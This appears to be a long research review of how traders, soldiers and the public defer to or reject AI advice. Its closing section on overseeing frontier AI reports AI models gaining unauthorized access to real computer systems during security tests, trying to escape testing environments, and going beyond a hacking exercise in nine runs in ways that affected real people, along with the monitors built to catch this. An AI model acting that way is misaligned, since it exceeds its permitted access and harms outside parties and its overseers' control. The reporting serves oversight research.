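All three companies were reasonable investments, so the experiment cannot show whether experts were better at rejecting bad advice. Participants rated their own expertise, and only nine called themselves experts. Rahman and colleagues did not measure risk tolerance, which may differ between beginners and advanced investors.

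### How few of the participants were traders

Much of the research on how "traders" or "investors" respond to algorithms tested people who were not finance professionals. In the investment experiments by Bizer, Holzmeister, Pal, Filiz, Hanaki, Rahman, Yang and their colleagues, at least 2,500 people decided whether to follow an algorithm or advice based on one. More than 650 were students, and most of the rest were retail investors, bank customers or members of the public. Only Yang's 27 bankers took part as finance professionals, and they were advising on personal loans.

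The lending studies cover people making real decisions at work, but a loan officer's job differs from a trader's. The officer can interview the borrower and may learn information missing from the model's data, whereas a trader often uses the same price data as the algorithm. A trader also sees profits and losses every day, while an officer may wait months for a default. It is therefore unknown whether professional traders follow algorithms more or less than lay investors do, or whether more risk-tolerant traders behave differently.

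A trading firm could test whether risk tolerance changes how much traders defer to an algorithm by recording each trader's first view, the algorithm's signal, the final trade and the result, and measuring risk tolerance separately. It would have to combine many traders' records, because a trader who overrides the algorithm once a week would need about 12 years to show that her overrides are right 55% of the time rather than 50%.

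## How soldiers and security officials respond to AI advice

An officer who approves an air strike on a machine's recommendation may kill civilians if the machine is wrong, though she may be far from danger herself. Like a trader, she may not learn for a long time whether the machine was right. In most experiments, military personnel have been less willing to follow machines than critics of military AI fear. But those experiments were surveys and simple simulations, and press reports from recent wars describe more deference.

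### Forecasters who discounted good advice

The best-known evidence on security officials concerns forecasts. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though this preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. In the fourth experiment, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

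A professional can be right to give advice little weight if she is much better than her adviser. Suppose that her errors and the algorithm's are independent and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their typical errors (standard deviations) are s₁ and s₂, the weight of advice that minimizes her average squared error is:

$$w = \frac{s_1^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

If a professional and the algorithm are equally accurate, she should move halfway toward its answer, which would halve her average squared error. Moving only a fifth of the way would reduce it by 32%. A move that small would be best only if her typical error were half the algorithm's. The professionals in the experiment lost accuracy, so they evidently overestimated their own accuracy or underestimated the algorithm's.

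The officials who gave the machine's advice little weight did not necessarily dislike machines, because someone who is confident in her own forecasts may discount a colleague's advice just as much. Logg and colleagues link the officials' response to expertise in forecasting, not to risk tolerance. Nobody's life depended on the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would treat a recommendation to use force.

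### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied a task closer to combat. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

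After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten aircraft with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

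The main analysis covers the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed to check it.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. A statistical model estimates that, when the advice was wrong, civilians followed it in 18.2% of rounds and cadets in 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. The figures of 9.0% for civilians and 3.9% for cadets are lower because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. About 796 of the civilians' rounds would have had wrong advice, and they followed it in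 143, or 18%.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large to cover only those rounds. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those came with AI advice. That makes about 1,560 rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

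The count of "algorithm aversion" therefore seems to include people who were right at first and kept their answer when the AI agreed. If half the advice was right, civilians kept their first answer in about 90% of the rounds with right advice, and cadets did so in about 89%. Many of them had nothing to correct, so the similar figures do not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI. For the same reason, the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

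Cadets and civilians may have treated correct advice very differently. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the published counts imply the following rates.

| When the AI contradicted the first answer | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 35% | 10% |
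| Followed right advice | 20% | 49% |

On these figures, the cadets would have been far better at telling good advice from bad. But this result depends heavily on the assumption. If civilians' first answers had been right 65% of the time, they would have followed right and wrong advice at the same rate, in about 28% of disagreements. Judging how well each group used the advice would require the participants' actual first answers.

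### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. All the cadets had this education, so the study could not compare them with untrained cadets.

Some of the results count against the explanation. Cadets knew more about AI than civilians, but people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the other differences were controlled for. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so whatever protected them does not seem to have been specific to machines. The civilians' rates were similarly close (11.1% and 12.1%).

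The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to civilians. The researchers regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the experiment, but within it the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the other, so the description could not help anyone tell good advice from bad.

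Skill at the task is a plausible rival explanation. The civilians identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so many of them could barely do the task or were not trying. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick with her first answer. The model adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft depends heavily on luck. The spread of the civilians' scores suggests that only about a quarter of the variation reflected real differences in ability, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

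The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, but three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made anyone warier of AI advice. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The cadets also came from a selective academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

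The researchers did not measure risk tolerance. It may have had little effect, because participants faced no consequences for mistakes and the survey gave them no reason to fear shooting down a friendly aircraft more than letting a hostile one pass. Real air defense crews have to weigh those two mistakes against each other.

The cadets' results may not extend to other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Testing new cadets before and after a course, alongside classmates who had not yet taken it, would show whether the training makes a difference.

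### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

The machine's advice made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In the experiment, 81 trainee officers operated a simulated remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching or walking past and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

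Some clips included labels like those that image recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the correct decision. The researchers suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

Trainees often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, their published estimates imply that, even with the clearer video, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. At those rates, they usually shot the person holding a camera, who posed no threat. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these mistakes if the trainees had used them.

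The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the same clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error ranged from lowering the odds of a correct decision by a third to raising them by half. The trainees also had about 20 seconds to watch a single person. An operator monitoring dozens of video feeds might depend on labels much more because she could not watch every feed herself.

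### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest experimental study of military targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, they built a detailed replica of a decision aid that the military uses to select targets, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that it was unclear beforehand whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

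Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from the AI rather than human officers. The gap was especially large when a strike risked high collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. Co-author Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting.

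A comparison of AI with human analysts is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose personnel approved 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 70% of those that the AI recommended, when careful checking would have justified only 50% of either. They would follow the AI less often than the analysts, but still far too often. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether participants could have discovered the errors. Approving fewer of the AI's strikes is harmful algorithm aversion only if those strikes were better justified than participants believed.

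The larger gap at high collateral damage does not prove that high stakes make people distrust machines. An officer might value destroying a genuine military target at 10 units and believe that 90% of the human analysts' targets are genuine, compared with 80% of the AI's. A strike is then worth 9 units on average if an analyst recommends it and 8 if the AI does. If she approves a strike only when this value exceeds the expected harm to civilians, she will approve both when the harm is below 8 units, but only the analyst's when it is between 8 and 9.

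| Expected harm to civilians | Analyst's target | AI's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Approve | Approve |
| 8.5 units | Approve | Reject |
| 12 units | Reject | Reject |

Her trust in the AI is the same in every row, but it affects her decision only when the harm is close to the value of the strike. If few strikes with low collateral damage are close calls, a small, constant difference in trust would produce the pattern in the experiments. This officer cares only about averages, so risk tolerance need not be involved.

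The gap also depended on how much participants knew about the intelligence. According to the abstract, explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. This makes sense if participants had been using the source to judge the intelligence's quality. Once the officer in the example can examine the evidence about a target, she has less reason to care whether an analyst or a machine found it.

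A reader commenting below Schneier's post wrote, citing the paper's tables, that the second experiment included the explanatory data and the first did not. If so, the researchers did not randomly assign explanations within one group, and some other difference between the two experiments could have narrowed the gap.

The same comment reports that feeling vengeful toward the adversary, being male and being politically conservative predicted approval of strikes. These characteristics seem to describe who approves strikes in general. A vengeful officer who approves more strikes whether a human or an AI recommends them would follow more of the AI's recommendations without being more deferential to machines than her colleagues. The comment also reports that people with more technological knowledge were more certain of their decisions, but it does not mention risk tolerance.

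### Reports of hasty approval in Gaza

Press reports from Gaza describe soldiers who deferred to AI far more than participants in the experiments did. The reports concern Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants. Responsible Statecraft, summarizing an investigation by +972 Magazine, reports that Lavender scored every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in Schneier's post, mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

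Other accounts dispute this. According to Sharma, the Israeli military says Lavender is a database for organizing and cross-referencing existing intelligence. An NZ Herald article says an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendations, and a senior officer then adds those that pass to a bank of targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how Lavender was used to the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

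If they are right, soldiers' attitudes to AI may have mattered less than their orders. Suppose commanders decide that everyone with a score above 80 is a legitimate target. A soldier who approves such a target in 20 seconds may doubt the score but believe she has no authority to question it. The commanders decided to defer to the machine when they chose the cutoff, and an experiment on the soldier's judgment would not measure that decision.

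An AI system can also produce more recommendations than people have time to check. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. Reviewing those 50 would take one officer 25 hours at half an hour each, or about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each.

Officers who are averse to AI could therefore still approve many more strikes when they use it. If they approved all of the human team's targets, there would be 100 strikes a year, but if they rejected half of the AI's, there would still be more than 9,000. Shereshevsky argues that armed forces once lacked the capacity to find and attack everything the law permitted, and that the abundance of AI-generated targets removes this practical limit on destruction even when every target is lawful. The argument is theoretical, and he notes that a state intent on widespread destruction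 might pursue it without AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026).

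A survey is a poor guide to how soldiers behave under operational pressure, because participants assess a handful of cases with no commander waiting, no comrades in danger and no fatigue from weeks of similar decisions. They also know that researchers are watching, which may encourage them to appear careful. *Black Box Warfare* shows that soldiers can be more skeptical of an AI than of a human analyst when they have the chance to think, but it does not show that an army will give them that chance.

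### Deadly errors in both directions

Accidents in real military operations show people relying on machines both too much and too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had identified the plane as civilian, but the sailors operating it were under extreme stress and trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

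During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American military aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to both incidents, and the people responsible for the system did not stop it.

Making crews more willing to follow machines might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the airmen. These cases do not show which error is more common among soldiers, because investigators examine disasters and seldom record when a crew used a machine well. They also do not show that the crews differed in risk tolerance. The crews had different equipment, threats and procedures, any of which could explain why one overruled its system and others did not.

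### What senior officers say they trust

The cadets in these experiments were at the start of their careers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior command. Most were aged 36 to 55. In October 2023 they read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army might use in a large war, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5.

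The survey was a conjoint experiment, meaning it randomly varied several features of each description at once to estimate each feature's effect. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian casualties instead of the fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
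| International oversight instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian casualties mattered almost three times as much as precision. When casualties were highest, average trust was 0.47 (about 2.9 on the original five-point scale), just below neutral. The number of American soldiers the technology saved mattered less than the number of civilians it killed, although some officers compared the two. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

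The officers' answers show more clearly what they want from a military technology than how they would respond to its advice. An officer may distrust a weapon that kills many civilians because she thinks using it is wrong, even if she believes it works as designed. The survey did not ask officers to accept or reject a recommendation, and stated trust has predicted behavior poorly in other professions.

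Lushenko reports that trust differed only slightly between ranks and attributes this to a strong shared professional culture. But almost everyone in the sample was already a senior officer, so the survey could not show whether trust changes between a soldier's first year and twentieth. Killgore found that soldiers were more willing to take risks after violent combat, but Lushenko's article gives no estimate of the effect of combat experience, so it does not show whether such soldiers also trust machines more.

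Officers who favored requiring congressional approval for the military use of AI trusted it more, by 0.14, though the evidence for this difference is weak. One possible reason, Lushenko suggests, is that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when AI causes an accident. In an earlier survey of cadets, Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also found support for AI that follows domestic and international law.

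### When other people pay for the mistake

When a decision's consequences fall on others, the person deciding could become more or less likely to defer to a machine. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes a suggestion that people are more open to algorithms when deciding for others than for themselves, because such decisions feel more distant. Dobos and colleagues discuss another reason for greater deference, moral buffering, in which an operator feels less guilt because she can share responsibility with the machine. An officer may instead reject a machine's advice because she cannot justify killing civilians on that basis.

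*Black Box Warfare* found that participants resisted the AI most when more civilians were at risk, which suggests they weren't using it as a moral buffer, a way to share guilt with the machine. But the harm was imaginary, so they had no real guilt to share. Moral buffering might appear only in combat, or only after a soldier has made many such decisions.

Deference also depends on what the AI advises. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then received random feedback from a robot. They followed the feedback too readily, which reduced their accuracy by about 20%. However, they were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they seem to have needed more persuasion to kill than to hold fire.

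An officer can have good reasons for this asymmetry, just as a radiologist can for her biopsy threshold. If the officer considers killing a civilian 19 times as bad as letting a combatant escape, she should strike only when she is more than 95% sure of the target. She should reject a machine's recommendation to strike if its confidence is only 90%, but accept nearly every recommendation to hold fire. She would therefore look averse to AI in an experiment that contained only recommendations to strike, and deferential in one that contained only recommendations to hold fire.

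Soldiers are also responsible for one another, which can make them more willing to shoot. The Australian trainees who shot people carrying cameras had orders to protect colleagues on the ground, and they may have feared failing those colleagues more than harming a stranger. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when troops were under fire. People fly these drones remotely, so the preference is not evidence about AI advice, but it suggests that soldiers may want a person close to the decision when their comrades' lives depend on it.

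Danger to others appears to change which advice people follow. It seems to make them demand more evidence before an action that could harm civilians, and perhaps less before one that protects their own side. There is little evidence that it makes them better at recognizing a machine's mistakes. The West Point cadets may have had that ability, but nobody's life was at stake in their task.

None of these experiments compared danger to others with danger to oneself. Researchers could do this by giving soldiers the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, some to strike and some to hold fire, and randomly varying whether a mistake in the scenario would endanger civilians, comrades or the soldier making the decision. If they also measured risk tolerance beforehand, they could see whether it affects how much soldiers defer to the AI only when the soldiers themselves are in danger.

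## How national culture and familiarity with AI affect deference

The West Point study compared American cadets with civilians from nine countries, so nationality may explain part of a gap that looks like the result of military training. Comparisons between countries can mislead in a similar way, because people in different countries also differ in their employers and in how much they have used AI.

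Suppose pilots at an airline in one country accept 80% of their software's recommendations, while those at an airline in another country accept 60%. National culture, meaning the values and habits common in a country, could explain the gap. So could organizational culture, if the first airline disciplines pilots who override the software and the second does not. The first group may also have used such software for longer. Of these three possible causes, an airline could change only the last two, by revising its rules or giving its pilots more practice.

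### A survey in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how familiarity with AI affects deference by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities. The civilians in the West Point comparison came from this survey.

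Participants did the same aircraft task as the cadets, with advice from an AI or a human analyst in most rounds. They switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, counting rounds in which the adviser had agreed with them. The researchers did not measure risk tolerance.

Each participant also received a score from 0 to 1 for AI background. Familiarity and experience each counted for two fifths of the score, and knowledge for one fifth. The table shows how often people would switch after advice from the AI, according to the researchers' models.

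| AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, or using a product they recognized as AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background in AI are slightly averse to it, those with a little background are the most prone to automation bias, and those with the most rely on AI about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

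The models compare people with others in the same country, so differences between countries cannot explain the curve. But the paper does not report results by country, so it does not show whether, for example, Japanese participants deferred more than French ones.

### How far to trust the curve

The shape of the curve is less certain than the table suggests. For the combined score, b, the model is:

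$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{chance of switching}}{\text{chance of not switching}}\right) = \text{constant} + 1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2$$

Predicted switching peaks at b = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Participants scored 0.23 on average, and three quarters scored below about 0.31, so the model predicts that most of them would switch more if they had a little more background. In the simple averages, the peak is at a much lower score, around 0.2.

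The 16% in the last row appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

Missing answers add to the uncertainty. The model uses only about two thirds of the rounds with AI advice, apparently because many participants did not answer questions about their politics or their attitudes to AI. People who know little about AI may be especially likely to answer "don't know" to the questions about AI.

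Switching more often is also not the same as automation bias. About half the advice was right, so someone who switched often may have corrected many mistakes. The curve shows how people's threshold for following advice varies with their background, but not how well they told right from wrong advice.

An appendix has some evidence on whether familiarity with AI helps people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had identified no more than two of the five practice aircraft, the researchers looked at switches from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. The share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Better first answers cannot explain the rise, because they would have left fewer mistakes to correct. This suggests that familiarity may help people judge advice on a task they find hard, although few participants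 had the highest AI background scores. But in the West Point comparison, a stronger AI background did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice.

The Dunning-Kruger explanation is also untested. People who overestimate their knowledge of AI may defer to it too much, but the researchers did not measure whether people overestimated it. Those who overestimate their skill at the task may instead defer too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

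### Difficulty and the adviser's description

Other factors affected switching about as much as AI background did. People switched more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when an AI advised them and 4.1 when a human did. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly followed the AI in 18% of rounds, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

Describing the adviser as extensively tested, instead of still being tested, raised switching by less than 2 points on average. The description mattered more to skilled participants. Those with perfect practice scores switched in about 20% of rounds when the AI was described as tested and 16% when it was described as still being tested. Participants with low scores switched about equally often under both descriptions. The description also mattered little to people who distrusted AI in general.

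People followed a human analyst more often than an AI when both had been tested, but they followed the AI more often when both were still being tested. The researchers suggest that people may expect even an unfinished AI to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

### Familiarity since 2022

Participants answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Many people who had almost no experience of AI then have since used it at work or at home, so most people may now be further along the curve. But the survey's questions about experience would not distinguish someone who uses a chatbot every day from someone who has also learned where it fails. If familiarity improves judgment only when people discover the AI's mistakes, daily use of a reliable chatbot might increase deference without the later decline.

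No one seems to have directly replicated the curve. The closest recent evidence concerns stated trust. In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, which covers 1,921 people from 20 countries, those who understood statistics better reported less trust in algorithms for high-stakes decisions but more trust in familiar algorithms for low-stakes ones. This suggests that knowledge makes people more selective about when they trust algorithms, but the finding does not show whose advice they would follow.

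### Students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

A drone simulation with 120 students from each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey provides more direct evidence on national differences in behavior. Three papers report different parts of what appears to be the same experiment, so they do not independently confirm one another. None measured risk tolerance.

The students supervised five simulated drones. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, reports the part of the study in which software marked suspected targets in red when its confidence was fairly high and yellow when it was lower. Green meant that a target was unlikely. Before deciding whether to attack, students could request a sharper picture, which took three seconds to appear. The red and green signals were right 80% of the time. The yellow warnings were right 80% of the time for half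 the students and 20% for the rest.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before the task (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Requested the sharper picture | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Identified the target correctly | 82% | 80% | 76% |

The Turkish students trusted automation least but also checked it least. If researchers had asked only about trust, they would probably have predicted that these students would check it most.

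All three groups agreed with the software's red and yellow alarms about equally often. But the Turkish students accepted fewer correct alarms than the other two groups, and more false ones than the Americans. Their threshold for following advice was similar, but they were worse at telling correct alarms from false ones. The software's reliability affected agreement far more than nationality did.

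The published statistics appear to be calculated as if each student's two sessions came from different people, which makes the differences between countries look more certain than they are. Those differences may also not be caused by nationality. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. The American students studied information science, while the others studied business. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in background could affect their results.

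### When software shows its reasons

In another part of the experiment in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, software offered to reroute drones that were about to collide. Some students saw only the offer, while others also saw the predicted collision highlighted on the map.

| Average number of new routes accepted | Collision not highlighted | Collision highlighted |
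|---|---|---|
| United States and Turkey | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Taiwan | 11.3 | 14.7 |

Without highlighting, the Taiwanese students accepted about twice as many routes as the others. With highlighting, the differences between countries could have been due to chance. Acceptance rates ranged from 22% among Turkish students who could not see the reason to 79% among Taiwanese students who could.

The Taiwanese students' readiness to accept unexplained advice served them well in this task. The collision warnings were right 90% of the time and the suggested routes always worked. Accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between drones, though it would have added a few unnecessary detours. The American and Turkish students' reluctance therefore looks more like algorithm aversion. Chien and colleagues instead call the Taiwanese students' behavior automation bias and attribute it to a culture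 in which people defer to authority.

Trust also mattered more when students could not see the reason for a new route. Its correlation with the number of routes accepted was 0.30 without highlighting and 0.09 with it, and the 0.09 could be due to chance. Without highlighting, the correlation was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan, but with only 30 students from each country in this condition, these differences could also be due to chance.

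### Uncertainty avoidance and national averages

Many studies of culture and technology use national scores that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. His scales include individualism, power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal) and uncertainty avoidance (how much they dislike unclear or unknown situations).

Uncertainty avoidance is closer to ambiguity aversion than to low risk tolerance. Its effect on deference is hard to predict because a person who dislikes uncertainty might welcome a machine that gives a definite answer or reject one whose workings are unclear.

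Chien, Lewis and colleagues, who ran the drone experiment, measured the trait in each student. The table compares their results, reported in *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five Personality Traits*, with Hofstede's national scores.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's national score for uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 69 | 85 |
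| Students' average score (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.55 | 3.92 |
| Correlation between students' scores and their trust in automation | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Hofstede's scores, which came from surveys of IBM employees fifty years ago, suggest that Americans should dislike uncertainty least, but the American students disliked it most. Students now may differ from those employees in age, education and experience of technology.

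In both Turkey and the United States, students who disliked uncertainty more also reported more trust in automation. Hofstede's national scores for uncertainty avoidance show the opposite pattern. Turkey has the highest score and its students trusted automation least, while the United States has the lowest score and its students trusted it most. An employer who relied on the national pattern to predict which Turkish applicants would distrust automation would therefore have chosen the wrong applicants.

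Even an accurate national average predicts little about one person. The published figures imply that students' scores within each country had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, roughly twice the gap between the American and Turkish averages. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American student would score higher than a randomly chosen Turkish student only about 64% of the time. Professionals are even harder to predict from a national average, because people choose their careers, employers select them, and training changes them.

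Across all 360 students, uncertainty avoidance explained only about 3% of the variation in stated trust. The three papers do not report whether it predicted which students checked the software or followed it. The Turkish students' behavior suggests that this can't be reliably inferred from stated trust.

A country's political system may also affect what people say about AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) analyzed a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries and found that people in less democratic countries reported more trust in AI. The pattern held after they controlled for AI literacy and for how individualistic each country was. But people under an authoritarian government may be more careful about criticizing a technology their government promotes, so the survey cannot show that they would defer to AI more.

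### Whether professional culture outweighs national culture

To compare the influence of profession and nationality, researchers need people who do the same job in different countries, or people from different countries who work for the same employer. The NATO unit that flies E-3A radar surveillance aircraft is a good example of the second, because its crews come from many countries but share aircraft and procedures.

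*Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* reports a survey of these crews about teamwork and their openness to criticism. Nationalities differed significantly on three of the five questions, even though the crews shared a job and an employer. But the differences did not match the patterns in each country's cultural scores, which were calculated from the survey. An employer might therefore learn something from a person's nationality, but could not tell what from the cultural scores.

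At one international airline, pilots who identified as Western differed from those who identified as Asian in how much they liked automation, and pilots who had grown up between cultures were in the middle. This comparison holds profession and employer constant, but a pilot who likes automation wouldn't necessarily follow it when it is wrong.

Pierobon (2026) argues in *Cockpit Culture Clash* that training for multinational crews should develop a professional culture that supersedes national norms. Pilots' safety culture seems to produce near-unanimous answers about familiar flight hazards, but nobody appears to have tested whether it makes pilots from different countries respond alike to a machine's wrong advice.

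Organizations can also differ greatly within one country. Kahn and colleagues examine air defense in the US Army and the US Navy, where national culture is unlikely to explain any difference in how crews use automation. Horowitz and Kahn note that the Army's established practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003. A soldier raised in another country who joined the same battery would have learned the same practice.

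Employers also control many of the conditions that affect deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organizations can reduce the bias, but that accidents can still happen, especially when people are under stress. They recommend that organizations review their policies regularly as the technology changes, because a habit of deferring that suited an older system may be dangerous with a new one.

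## Whether profession should decide who oversees frontier AI

A company that needs people to check its AI systems could recruit former pilots, because they learned to cross-check their instruments. It could make a similar argument for doctors, accountants or security engineers. Whether recruiting by profession makes sense depends on how closely the new job resembles the old one and how much people differ between professions.

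### What overseers do

At the end of 2026, overseers approve or stop what AI agents do, review records of the agents' work, judge test results and audit companies. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, for example by running code or filling in forms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells people who use Claude in a web browser to review its proposed actions before approving them, especially on new websites.

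At Anthropic, software makes some oversight decisions before a person does. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program it built after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. If a model tries to escape its testing environment, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Reviewing records is a much larger job. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 400 years of full-time work.

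People who judge test results have to read them thoroughly and interpret them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the runs and affected real people and organizations. Someone who read three runs at random would have had a 48% chance of missing all nine. Reviewers also have to work out whether a model knew that its targets were real, which its actions may not make clear.

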